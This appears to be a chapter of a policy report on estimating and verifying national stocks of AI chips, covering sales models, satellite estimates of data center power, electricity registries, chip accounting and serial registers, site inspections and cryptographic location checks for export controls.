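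Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Nobody outside the operators knows the actual delay. A census could settle this with one question asking operators how many of their chips are working.

Retirements, which Epoch AI does not subtract, matter much less. The Nvidia and Google chips it lists for 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Scrapping all of them would have cut the world total by 8 percent at the end of 2025 and by about 4 percent in September 2026. In number of chips, however, they make up about 3.2 million of the roughly 20 million accelerators shipped by late 2025, or 16 percent. Ignoring retirements therefore distorts a chip count about twice as much as a measure of computing capacity.

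The larger gap is location, because sales figures show that a chip left its designer but not which country it reached. Epoch AI now uses customs records and domestic production to divide the total, and estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records don't accurately capture smuggled chips, so Epoch AI models them separately. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* explains that this model covers chips and servers physically moved into China but not chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, so it would not include ByteDance's use of the B200s in Norway.

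### Lists of known supercomputers

Another way to measure the stock is to list large machines individually. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose data went into Epoch AI's public collection, covers more than 500 systems. The researchers started from company announcements, news reports and earlier lists, and recorded each system's chips, speed, location, owner and power. When a source gave only some of these facts, they could estimate the others. For example, a report of 10,000 H100s in Texas is enough to calculate the peak speed and estimate the power load.

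The hard part of checking such a list is deciding whether two reports describe the same machine. A cloud company might announce 16,000 GPUs for an unnamed customer in March, and an AI developer might announce a new 16,000-GPU cluster in June. Listing them separately counts the GPUs twice if they are the same machine, and merging them omits 16,000 GPUs if they are not. Some announced systems are never built, so the analyst also needs to judge whether each one exists.

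The study's list covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Such estimates divide the capacity on a list by the total from chip sales, so an error in the sales total also makes the coverage figure wrong. The list covered clusters of Nvidia chips, which companies like to announce, much better than Google's TPUs, which Google rarely discusses site by site.

The United States had about 75 percent of the listed capacity and China 15 percent. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about Chinese computing is generally scarce. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters. Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose their chips, since publicly claiming to hold thousands of restricted Nvidia chips could prompt an investigation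 of whoever supplied them.

The list's absolute figure for China is almost certainly too low, but the evidence is mixed on whether China's 15 percent share is also too low. The list misses most of the American stock too, and if it misses the same proportion in both countries, the shares are still correct. The customs estimate of China's share is lower, at about 10 percent, but it covers a longer period and probably misses some diverted chips.

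The best-known list of this kind is the Top500, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It is a poor measure of a country's AI capacity for three reasons. Entry is voluntary, and most large AI developers do not enter. The ranking test, Linpack, solves a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, while AI work mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, and Google's TPUs have no circuits for 64-bit numbers. China has also largely stopped taking part. It had 228 systems on the list in November 2019 and 47 in June 2025, although its computing capacity grew greatly over that period.

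Microsoft entered one AI machine, Eagle, in the ranking in 2023. Its 14,400 H100s performed 561 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on the test, or about 39 trillion each. At that rate, the hypothetical 100 MW site, with 71,000 H100s, would score 2.8 × 10¹⁸, about 1.5 times the score of the machine that led the ranking at the end of 2025. SpaceX's Colossus site is larger than the hypothetical one and has never appeared in the ranking.

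### Estimating a building's power from its cooling

Analysts can find data centers that nobody has announced, because the buildings are hard to hide. Epoch AI starts from news reports, social media and company statements, and sometimes finds sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in New Albany, Ohio, its analysts noticed others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. When they read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for newly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

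Rows of cooling units with fans on top, lines of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a factory or warehouse. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are detailed enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

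Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment sets a limit on the computing load. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given the number and size of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying the result by the site's peak PUE gives the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

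At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. If the cooling overhead is 1.1, a plausible value used here for illustration, the computers could draw about 190 MW.

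The match is much closer than Epoch AI expects in general. Based on the specifications, the true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI could check the model against another figure, such as a chip count, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI believes that 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity. But it tuned the model on some of these reference sites, so errors at new sites may be larger.

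The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI's first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for its size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside. One of these data centers can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

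Permits help to fill such gaps. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a builder usually needs an air quality permit that lists the generators' number and power. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak load, but the largest new sites increasingly have much less. Permits also describe plans, which can change, and many local governments don't put permits online. Epoch AI therefore compares as many sources as it can find. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of each building's power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

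### Coverage of the site list

Epoch AI's list of sites began in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By July 2026 it had more than 60 sites worldwide with a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed capacity (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). By September 16 it had 86 sites and covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's capacity (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). The share for December 3 is 46 percent.

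The July figures do not fit together well. If 12 million H100-equivalents were 27 percent of the world's operating capacity, the total was about 44 million. Epoch AI's sales estimates suggest that companies had bought only about 32 million by then and had installed fewer. Liang's description includes sites under construction, so the 12 million probably includes some capacity that was not yet running and that the 27 percent leaves out.

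The list's share of the world's computing capacity rose from 27 to 44 percent in about two months, mostly because of better searching. The world's stock grew by perhaps 17 percent in that time, so the capacity on the list must have nearly doubled, far faster than new capacity was being built. Someone who read the list as a time series would mistake newly found old buildings for a surge in construction. A census would have the same problem in its early years as it added missing sites to its frame.

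The latest coverage figure is 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. If the world stock is about 42 million H100-equivalents, the covered share is 19 million. Even if that 19 million were exactly right, the interval would imply a world total between 24 million and 63 million. Epoch AI's analysts know much more about individual sites than about how many they have missed.

The list excludes some capacity by design. It mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. China is again hard to see. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of the data, notes that only three of the 86 sites are Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. China therefore has 3.5 percent of the listed sites, but estimates from customs and production records put its share of the chips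 at about a tenth.

### Why power does not identify chips

Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of little use for tracking computing power, because analysts can't easily tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that analysts can still use images to verify construction independently and make rough estimates of capacity. Its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, found that companies' announcements and permits did not always match what was on the ground.

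The cooling results suggest that Heim and Pilz were right about chips but too pessimistic about power. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's *Data centers* and *Google Omaha*.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| SpaceX Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
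| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 2,290 |

The New Carlisle data center uses a quarter more power than the one in Abilene but has a fifth less computing capacity, because it runs on Amazon's Trainium chips. Google's Omaha data center is harder to assess from satellite images alone. Epoch AI expects the site's power to rise by two-thirds by 2028 and its capacity to grow four and a half times, as Google installs newer TPUs. If Google replaced the chips without adding power, the only change outside the building would be some delivery trucks.

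Epoch AI usually has to infer which chips a site uses. It estimates which chips the owner has been buying, assumes that they go into service a quarter after the sale, and divides the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If the Omaha building's 190 MW went entirely to TPU v5e chips, which Google was buying in 2024, Epoch AI's usual allowance of 1.74 times the chip's rated power would imply about 485,000 chips, or 96,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips were v6e, the next generation, there would be 287,000, or 267,000 H100-equivalents. Guessing the wrong generation would therefore put the estimate off by a factor of nearly three, far more than any likely mistake about the fans.

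This method also makes the site estimates depend on the sales estimates. Epoch AI uses its sales data to decide which chips are in the buildings, then divides the sites' total by worldwide sales to calculate coverage. If it had overestimated how quickly Google moved to newer TPUs, both totals would be too high and would still appear to agree. Chip counts published by site owners are much better evidence, but they are rare, and estimates for the other sites can change. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on November 6, 2026, it cut its estimate of the capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, partly because it had decided that some of the chips were an older model.

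### The Berkeley Lab model

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimates how much electricity all American data centers use. Like Epoch AI's sales model, its method starts from shipments, here of servers, storage and network equipment. The researchers estimate how much of each type is in use by assuming how many years it stays in service. They multiply that stock by the type's average power and by a PUE for the kind of building it is in, then add up the results.

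The average power an AI server draws is hard to estimate. For example, 100,000 eight-accelerator servers rated at 10 kilowatts each would use 6.8 terawatt-hours a year if they drew 60 percent of their rated power on average and the PUE were 1.3. At 80 percent, they would use 9.1 terawatt-hours. Only the operators know their actual average, and it varies among them. The model also gives a national total without showing where the equipment is, so a utility can't use it to identify which substation will be short of power.

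The lab's 2024 report projected that the data center share of US electricity would rise from 4.4 percent in 2023 to between 6.7 and 12 percent in 2028. The 2026 report puts the share at roughly 4.5 percent now and 9.5 to 15 percent by 2030, with a central figure of 11.8 percent, according to Marshall (2026) in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*. The new range looks higher mainly because it is for 2030 instead of 2028.

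Steady growth toward the 2024 report's range would have put data centers' share of electricity use between 5.2 and 6.6 percent in 2025. If the lab's figure of 4.5 percent is for that year, the share grew more slowly than even the low projection, or the lab has changed its assumptions about how heavily the equipment is used. Reaching 11.8 percent by 2030 would then require the share to grow by about 21 percent a year, almost as fast as in the 2024 report's high projection. Both reports rely on modeled consumption, so comparing them can't establish whether actual electricity use or the modeling changed.

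### Utility returns and large-load registries

Utilities measure electricity consumption directly and report it to EIA every year on Form EIA-861. The form divides sales among residential, commercial, industrial and transportation customers in each state. Data centers mostly fall into the commercial class, along with shops, offices and schools. A data center that draws 100 MW all year adds 876,000 megawatt-hours to that class. An increase of that size would stand out in a small rural utility's return, but in a large city utility's return it could be mistaken for the effect of a hot summer.

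On December 1, 2026, Congress passed a bipartisan act on affordability and jobs that requires EIA to revise Form EIA-861 to cover computing sites, 商傳媒 reports. A revised form could give the first regular national figures on metered data center consumption. EIA would have to decide how utilities identify computing sites, since a utility knows a customer's name, address and load but not what is in the building. A landlord's account could cover both a data center and three floors of offices. EIA would normally also have to put the changes through the same public comment procedure as its survey of operators.

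Grid regulators are building a separate record of the largest customers. According to 商傳媒, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission, has approved a proposal requiring utilities to report customers with loads of at least 50 MW to a large-load registry. The requirement covers PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes grid reliability rules, has also proposed standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at more than 100 kilovolts.

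A 50 MW site could hold about 36,000 H100s. In the hypothetical country with a million H100s, a registry with a 50 MW threshold would cover 60 percent of the chips by listing only the seven largest sites. Utilities would have a strong reason to keep the entries accurate because they must have enough power for each site. However, a developer could stay off the list by building two 45 MW sites instead of one 90 MW site.

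Registries of planned loads are much less reliable than registries of connected ones. A developer may request power from several utilities and build only where the first one agrees, so a 500 MW project listed in three queues could be counted as 1,500 MW. In an October 2026 filing to FERC about PJM, the Department of Energy argued that being able to track continuously whether a project enters service, or is delayed, reduced or canceled, would help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). A census would need the same information to avoid counting chips for projects that won't be built.

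### Power that no utility sells

Some operators generate their own electricity because the grid cannot supply it soon enough, and utility meters do not record that electricity. If a site draws 300 MW from its own gas turbines and 50 MW from the grid, its utility reports sales of 50 MW, and an estimate of the site's chips based on that figure would miss six-sevenths of them.

Other records cover part of the gap. The output of the turbines at this site does not appear in utility sales, but the turbines should appear in EIA's inventory of generators because the site has a grid connection. An analyst would have to match the two records by address and then estimate how much electricity the turbines generate. EIA's proposed survey of data center operators could collect the total directly if its questions cover electricity from every source.

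A site with no grid connection would be missing from both the utility returns and the generator inventory. Its turbines would still need an air quality permit, and their exhaust stacks are visible in satellite images. But permits can lag behind installation. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 gas turbines in aerial photographs of the Colossus site in Memphis, when its owner had applied for a permit for 15. Thermal images showed that most of the 35 were hot.

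## Checking reports by inspection, chip accounting and location tests

The photographs from Memphis showed that the equipment on the ground did not match a permit application. An agency that collects reports on AI chips needs routine ways to find such discrepancies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has looked for them in companies' pollution reports since the late 1980s and has published how inaccurate the reports were.

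### How accurate the toxic release reports were

US factories tell EPA each year how much of certain chemicals they released or handled as waste, and EPA publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories can use measurements they already have or make "reasonable estimates", as EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process* explains. The law does not require them to measure anything for this purpose.

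EPA audited 156 facilities to check the reports for 1987. According to EPA's *Data Quality Program*, the reported total was only about 2 percent too low. Individual figures were much less accurate: leaving out the zeros, more than three-quarters were within a factor of two of EPA's best estimate, but about 15 percent were wrong by a factor of ten or more. These errors mostly canceled out in the total because some factories reported too much and others too little. The auditors judged how well each factory had used its data and did not measure emissions themselves, so the audit could not reveal errors in the data.

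Chips are easier to count than fumes, so the figures in a chip census should be more accurate, but mistakes about who has to report may be just as common. EPA studied these mistakes in later site surveys, which were voluntary and confidential, according to its *TRI Data Quality Reports*. Factories wrongly left out about 5 percent of the chemicals they used and reported another 5 percent unnecessarily. Because the surveys were voluntary, the real error rate may have been higher. One paint maker reported its xylene but did not notice that the product it bought was 15 percent ethylbenzene, which was also on the list. Mistakes were rarer in industries where factories usually calculated their annual use than in those where they often assumed it. A university could similarly overlook accelerators that its departments had bought separately, so a census should require organizations near the 1,000-chip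 threshold to make an actual count.

### What a computer can check

EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Report Verification* (2017) sorts the program's thousands of automatic checks into five types. EPA has since proposed ending the program for every industry except oil and gas. The last column of the table gives a chip equivalent for each type of check.

| Type of check | What EPA compares | A chip return that would fail |
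|---|---|---|
| Range | A value with its possible limits, such as 8,784 hours in a year | 104 percent of the chips are working |
| Algorithm | Figures within one report, such as quarters with the annual total | 10,000 H100s are running at full speed on 5 MW, when the chips alone need 7 MW |
| Statistical | A facility with similar facilities | A site has three times the usual H100-equivalents per megawatt |
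| Outside data | A report with other datasets | The operator reports fewer chips than its supplier delivered |
| Year to year | A report with the previous one | The chip count is identical two years running |

Some checks run while the company fills in the form, and a few prevent it from filing until it fixes the problem. EPA staff review the rest of the warnings by hand. The company then explains or corrects the figure, and must keep its supporting records for at least three years.

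When checking toxic release reports, EPA staff concentrate on the largest releases and the largest changes. They also contact facilities that reported one year but not the next. Late reports accounted for less than half of one percent of the pounds reported from 2013 to 2016, and EPA's inspector general partly credited this follow-up in *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* (2020).

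Automatic checks are good at catching careless errors, but a company that understated its chips, megawatts and purchases by the same 20 percent would pass every check within its own return. Only somebody else's records could expose it. Such records can also reveal honest misunderstandings. A comparison of toxic release reports with sewage utilities' own monitoring data, hosted by the US utilities' association NACWA, found that companies had reported acids as released when they had used them to neutralize wastewater. The correct figure was often zero. In 1995 EPA sent each state a list of the facilities that had filed federal reports, and some states found facilities that had reported to the state or to EPA but not to both.

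### Balancing the chip account

Comparing two companies' records works best if each company's account covers every chip that arrives or leaves. Nuclear inspectors have used accounts like this for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, divides nuclear sites into areas and requires operators to track what enters and leaves each one. Between two physical counts, the material unaccounted for is

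unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

Suppose an operator starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 60,000, transfers 10,000 to another company and retires 5,000. It should finish with 145,000 chips. If it declares 138,000, it has 7,000 chips to explain, worth $210 million at $30,000 each.

For uranium powder or plutonium solution, the IAEA expects a gap between the recorded and measured amounts because no instrument measures them perfectly. The typical uncertainty is 0.3 percent at a uranium fuel factory and 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant. For countable items, such as fuel rods, the IAEA expects a gap of zero and investigates any other result. Chips are also countable, so the same standard suits them.

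The missing 7,000 may have an innocent explanation. The supplier may have delivered only 53,000 of the 60,000 chips on its invoice, or some may have been on a truck on December 31. The operator may also have sent broken chips back to the manufacturer without recording it. Breakage alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, which had to replace about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate the operator would have lost roughly 540 chips. It has already declared nine times that many retirements, so it would need good evidence that another 7,000 had failed.

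The IAEA also matches each shipment with its receipt and sends countries the results twice a year, much like two-sided reporting of leases. If the buyer reports receiving only 9,400 of the 10,000 transferred chips, the census agency has another 600 to look for.

Seals reduce how often inspectors must count chips. The hypothetical 100 MW site had 15,000 chips in crates. An inspector could count them once, seal the crates, and check only the seals on later visits. Some IAEA seals electronically log each opening. An inspector who found a broken seal would have to count the chips again to find out whether any were missing.

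An operator's chip account can balance and still be wrong, for example if the operator leaves a delivery of 20,000 chips out of both its receipts and its closing stock. The supplier's record would reveal the omission, but estimates of national chip sales are much too rough to do so. An operator could also send H100s abroad and replace them with the same number of older chips, which would leave the total unchanged. The account therefore needs a separate line for each model, and ideally the serial number of each chip.

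### A register of serial numbers

Several groups have proposed that governments keep such a list. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an advocacy group, asked BIS, the export control bureau, for a registry of sites in the United States that hold large groups of advanced chips. Most other proposals call for a record of the chips themselves. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* proposes a law requiring manufacturers to register high-end chips and companies to report later transfers to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners, covering exports and, where foreign governments cooperate, later sales abroad. In 2025, researchers recommended a less demanding rule that companies notify BIS whenever they export advanced AI chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers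 Say* (2025).

Nvidia's chips reach their users through several kinds of company, so a full registry would need something from each of them:

- **Chip designers** would file the serial number, model and first buyer of every chip.
- **Server builders**, such as Dell and Super Micro, would record which chips they put in which server and who bought it.
- **Distributors and resellers** would list the serial numbers they received and sold, with dates and buyers.
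- **Operators** would confirm each chip's arrival and site, and later report its sale, failure or scrapping.

Resellers would be the hardest to cover, because the few large distributors that handle AI chips sell to many small resellers around the world. BIS's existing export filings show what companies have shipped over the years, not what is at a site today, so they can't substitute for a registry. One BIS program already requires operators of approved data centers abroad to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and a domestic registry could copy that requirement.

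A chip register would be technically simple. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international register, notes that most manufacturers already give each AI chip a serial number. Even a register of all 20 million accelerators shipped by late 2025 would be a small database. The proposal recommends registering a broad range of chips at first, since deleting a chip from the list later is much easier than finding one that nobody listed.

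With serial numbers, an agency would know which 7,000 chips were missing and could look for them. A number that appears at two sites means there has been a mistake or a forgery. The agency could also test an operator's claim to have all 145,000 chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If 7,000 of the 145,000 were in another country, a request for 60 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

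Returning randomly selected chips would interrupt little work, because data centers routinely replace broken chips and BIS could lend replacements. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a chip with another chip's number on it, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The method can't check chips that were never in the register.

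### What inspectors can establish

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways to check where exported chips are. The last column of the table gives each method's main weakness.

| Check | Their rating | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Forged papers and hidden owners |
| Visiting the site | High | Sites that nobody has listed, and staged equipment |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Tampered or AI-generated video |
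| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Equipment staged for the camera |
| Random return requests | High | Chips outside the register |
| Timing a chip's replies | High | Chips in transit, in storage or switched off |

Before a site visit, the operator would send a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors would then check a random sample of chips. They should look for some of the listed chips in the racks, to catch entries for chips that do not exist, and look up some of the chips in the racks on the list, to catch undeclared chips. Inspectors need a list they may lawfully use, which rules out confidential statistical returns.

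In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors allege that three men connected with Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China. Inspectors allegedly saw non-working dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers in place of the missing machines, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the identity of the people they meet, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment runs. A better test is to have a running chip prove its identity with the cryptographic key inside it.

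Thorough inspections are of limited value if they cover the wrong buildings. Early IAEA inspections focused on individual facilities, which contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The IAEA has since used a much wider range of information about each country to plan its work. A chip agency would similarly need power records and satellite images to find undeclared buildings.

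It is less clear who should do the inspections. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would not be enough, so Avellar and Grunewald favor accredited private auditors. EPA considered outside verifiers for its greenhouse gas reports but decided to check the reports itself, arguing that this had several advantages for a federal program. An auditor paid by the operator may also hesitate to fail a good customer. A government could avoid that problem by choosing the auditor itself and charging the operator a fixed fee.

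### How many sites to visit, and which

If 5 percent of returns are false, the chance that 45 randomly chosen sites all filed accurate returns is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10 percent. An agency that inspects 45 sites at random therefore has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false return. The number of visits needed depends mainly on the share of false returns and hardly at all on the number of sites in the country.

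| Share of returns that are false | Visits for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 2% | 114 |
| 1% | 230 |

These figures assume that an inspector always recognizes a false return. If inspectors miss three in ten, the chance of finding at least one false return in 45 visits falls to 80 percent, and the agency needs 65 visits to restore it to 90 percent. Finding no false returns in 45 visits does not show that every return is honest. If 1 percent of returns were false, the agency would find none of them almost two times out of three.

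Choosing inspection sites at random can also miss the largest ones, as a random sample survey can. In the earlier example, 50 large sites out of 1,400 held 70 percent of the capacity, and 45 random visits would have a one-in-five chance of missing all 50.

Suppose that 70 of the 1,400 returns are false, and that each false return omits a fifth of the site's chips. Three of them come from large sites and omit 84,000 H100-equivalents in total. The other 67 come from small sites and together omit about 30,000. If the agency visited 45 sites at random, it would have only a 9 percent chance of including at least one of the three large sites. If it visited 35 large sites and ten small ones instead, that chance would rise to 98 percent, and the overall chance of finding at least one false return would rise from 90 to almost 99 percent.

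The agency should inspect some small sites, because operators who knew that inspectors never visited them could safely understate their chips or split a large site into several small ones on paper. Ten visits create some risk of being caught, but they give a poor estimate of the error. Each visited site would represent 135 others, so if the true figure were 30,000 hidden H100-equivalents, the estimate would be zero if inspectors found no false returns and about 60,000 if they found one.

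### Readings of power and heat

An inspector can count a few hundred chips in a day but not 145,000, so a measurement of the whole building would be useful. At research reactors, the IAEA does this by measuring the temperature and flow of the cooling water. Inspectors use these measurements to calculate how much power the reactor has produced and check whether that matches the operator's declaration.

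The same physics applies to a data center. If 2.4 tonnes of water pass through a cooling system every second and warm by 10 degrees Celsius, the water is removing about 100 MW of heat. An electricity meter gives a similar figure. Neither reading has been proven accurate as a test of declared chips, but simple arithmetic shows where the limits are likely to be.

Power readings are most useful for finding undeclared equipment. Suppose a site declares 50,000 H100s, which would draw about 70 MW at full load, including everything else in the building. If the meter shows 90 MW, the operator has to explain the extra 20 MW, which is enough for about 14,000 more H100s.

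They are much worse at finding missing chips. A site that declared 145,000 H100s but had only 138,000 would use about 5 percent less power than expected. The same drop would occur if all the chips were there but busy 57 percent of the time instead of 60. An inspector could rule out lower use by asking the operator to run every chip at full load for an hour. At the roughly $3,800 a month per GPU in SpaceX's June terms with Anthropic, this would take about $750,000 worth of computing time, and it would interrupt customers' work. Even then, the meter would measure how much power the site used but not what used it, so inspectors would still need to check a sample of the chips.

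### Timing a chip's reply

A chip can also provide evidence of its location. Advanced AI chips contain unique cryptographic keys for signing messages. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 1 millisecond is at most 100 kilometers away.

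The result is a maximum distance, because slow equipment or an indirect route can delay a reply but nothing can make it travel faster than light. Replies to several landmarks give several circles on the map, and the chip must be where they overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes comparing the delays with past measurements for each landmark, which may locate a chip more accurately. However, a dishonest owner could distort this estimate by deliberately slowing the replies. With simple maximum distances, slowing a reply would only make the circle larger and leave the chip's location unconfirmed.

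*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a small test of the idea with a rented cloud machine. The timings ruled out nine of 11 false data center locations around the world, but were consistent with the other two as well as the true one. One of the 169 measuring points that responded gave a physically impossible time because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The method discarded that result because it disagreed with the others.

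Variation in honest reply times limits the accuracy of location tests. An agency has to accept the slowest honest reply, and every extra millisecond it allows lets a cheat hide about 100 kilometers of fiber, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to time chips over mobile phone networks. Honest replies take between 27 and 57 milliseconds on an ordinary 5G network, and that 30-millisecond difference could hide a detour of about 3,000 kilometers. In a simulation, a special low-delay 5G service reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, and the test then caught every attempt to relay replies over 300 kilometers. An attacker could also set up a radio that imitated the phone company's, so the signal needs its own proof of origin.

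*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates timing as highly feasible within two to four years, though relatively imprecise. Avellar and Grunewald think it could take about one year. Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100. For export control, low precision is often good enough. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is no more than 200 kilometers away, which rules out China. But it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia, so a census could not use this reply to identify the chip's country, let alone its building.

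The number of different chips that reply would still be a useful minimum for the number that work. At the 100 MW site with 71,000 chips delivered, at most 54,000 could answer, because the other 17,000 were broken or in crates. The agency would learn nothing about those from timing alone.

### Location checks in December 2026

Congress is close to requiring some form of check on exported chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips that companies ship abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the act unanimously in March 2026. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to add it to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4 Congress had not passed the combined bill.

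The department may choose a method other than timing. The March version of the act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would also accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman objects that owners can prepare for regularly scheduled inspections. The department would have a year to introduce the requirement, and companies would have to report chips whose location they could not confirm. The March version also allowed, but did not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported chip. That record would be the closest thing in the act to a census, but it would omit chips that companies bought and installed in the United States.

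Nvidia is introducing location checks before the law requires them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026). The requirement does not cover American cloud companies or other designers' chips. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in its customers passing, so BIS would need to be able to test the results independently.

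The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's own product makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is a fairer complaint, because a test on one machine reveals little about how often correctly reported chips would fail if millions were checked.

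The direct cost looks small. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The higher annual figure would buy about 420 accelerators. Investigating false alarms could cost much more. If one in a thousand correctly reported chips failed a check each month, an operator with 145,000 of them would have to explain 145 cases a month.

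Privacy is a stronger objection, since whoever runs the landmarks could learn where each customer keeps its chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip with a more secure processor could contact the landmarks without identifying itself, work out its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area. That would be enough for export controls, but it would at most confirm for a census which country the chip was in, and the operator would still have to name the site.

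The security risks depend on what happens after a failed check. Anyone who took control of a landmark could falsify the timings, and anyone who copied a chip's key could answer from somewhere else. Some proposals would disable a chip that failed a check. *5G CATS* calculates that erasing a chip's key after one failed check would disable compliant chips, and recommends pausing the chip until it passes again. Operators would still worry that a network fault or a hacker could stop a whole data center. A census needs only the signed replies, so a law could require chips to send them without giving anyone the power to switch the chips off.

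## Combining the sources and keeping the count current

Inspections and location tests check one site or one chip at a time. To judge a national total, an agency has to compare it with totals from other evidence, which often use different units and cover different dates.

### The same capacity measured four ways

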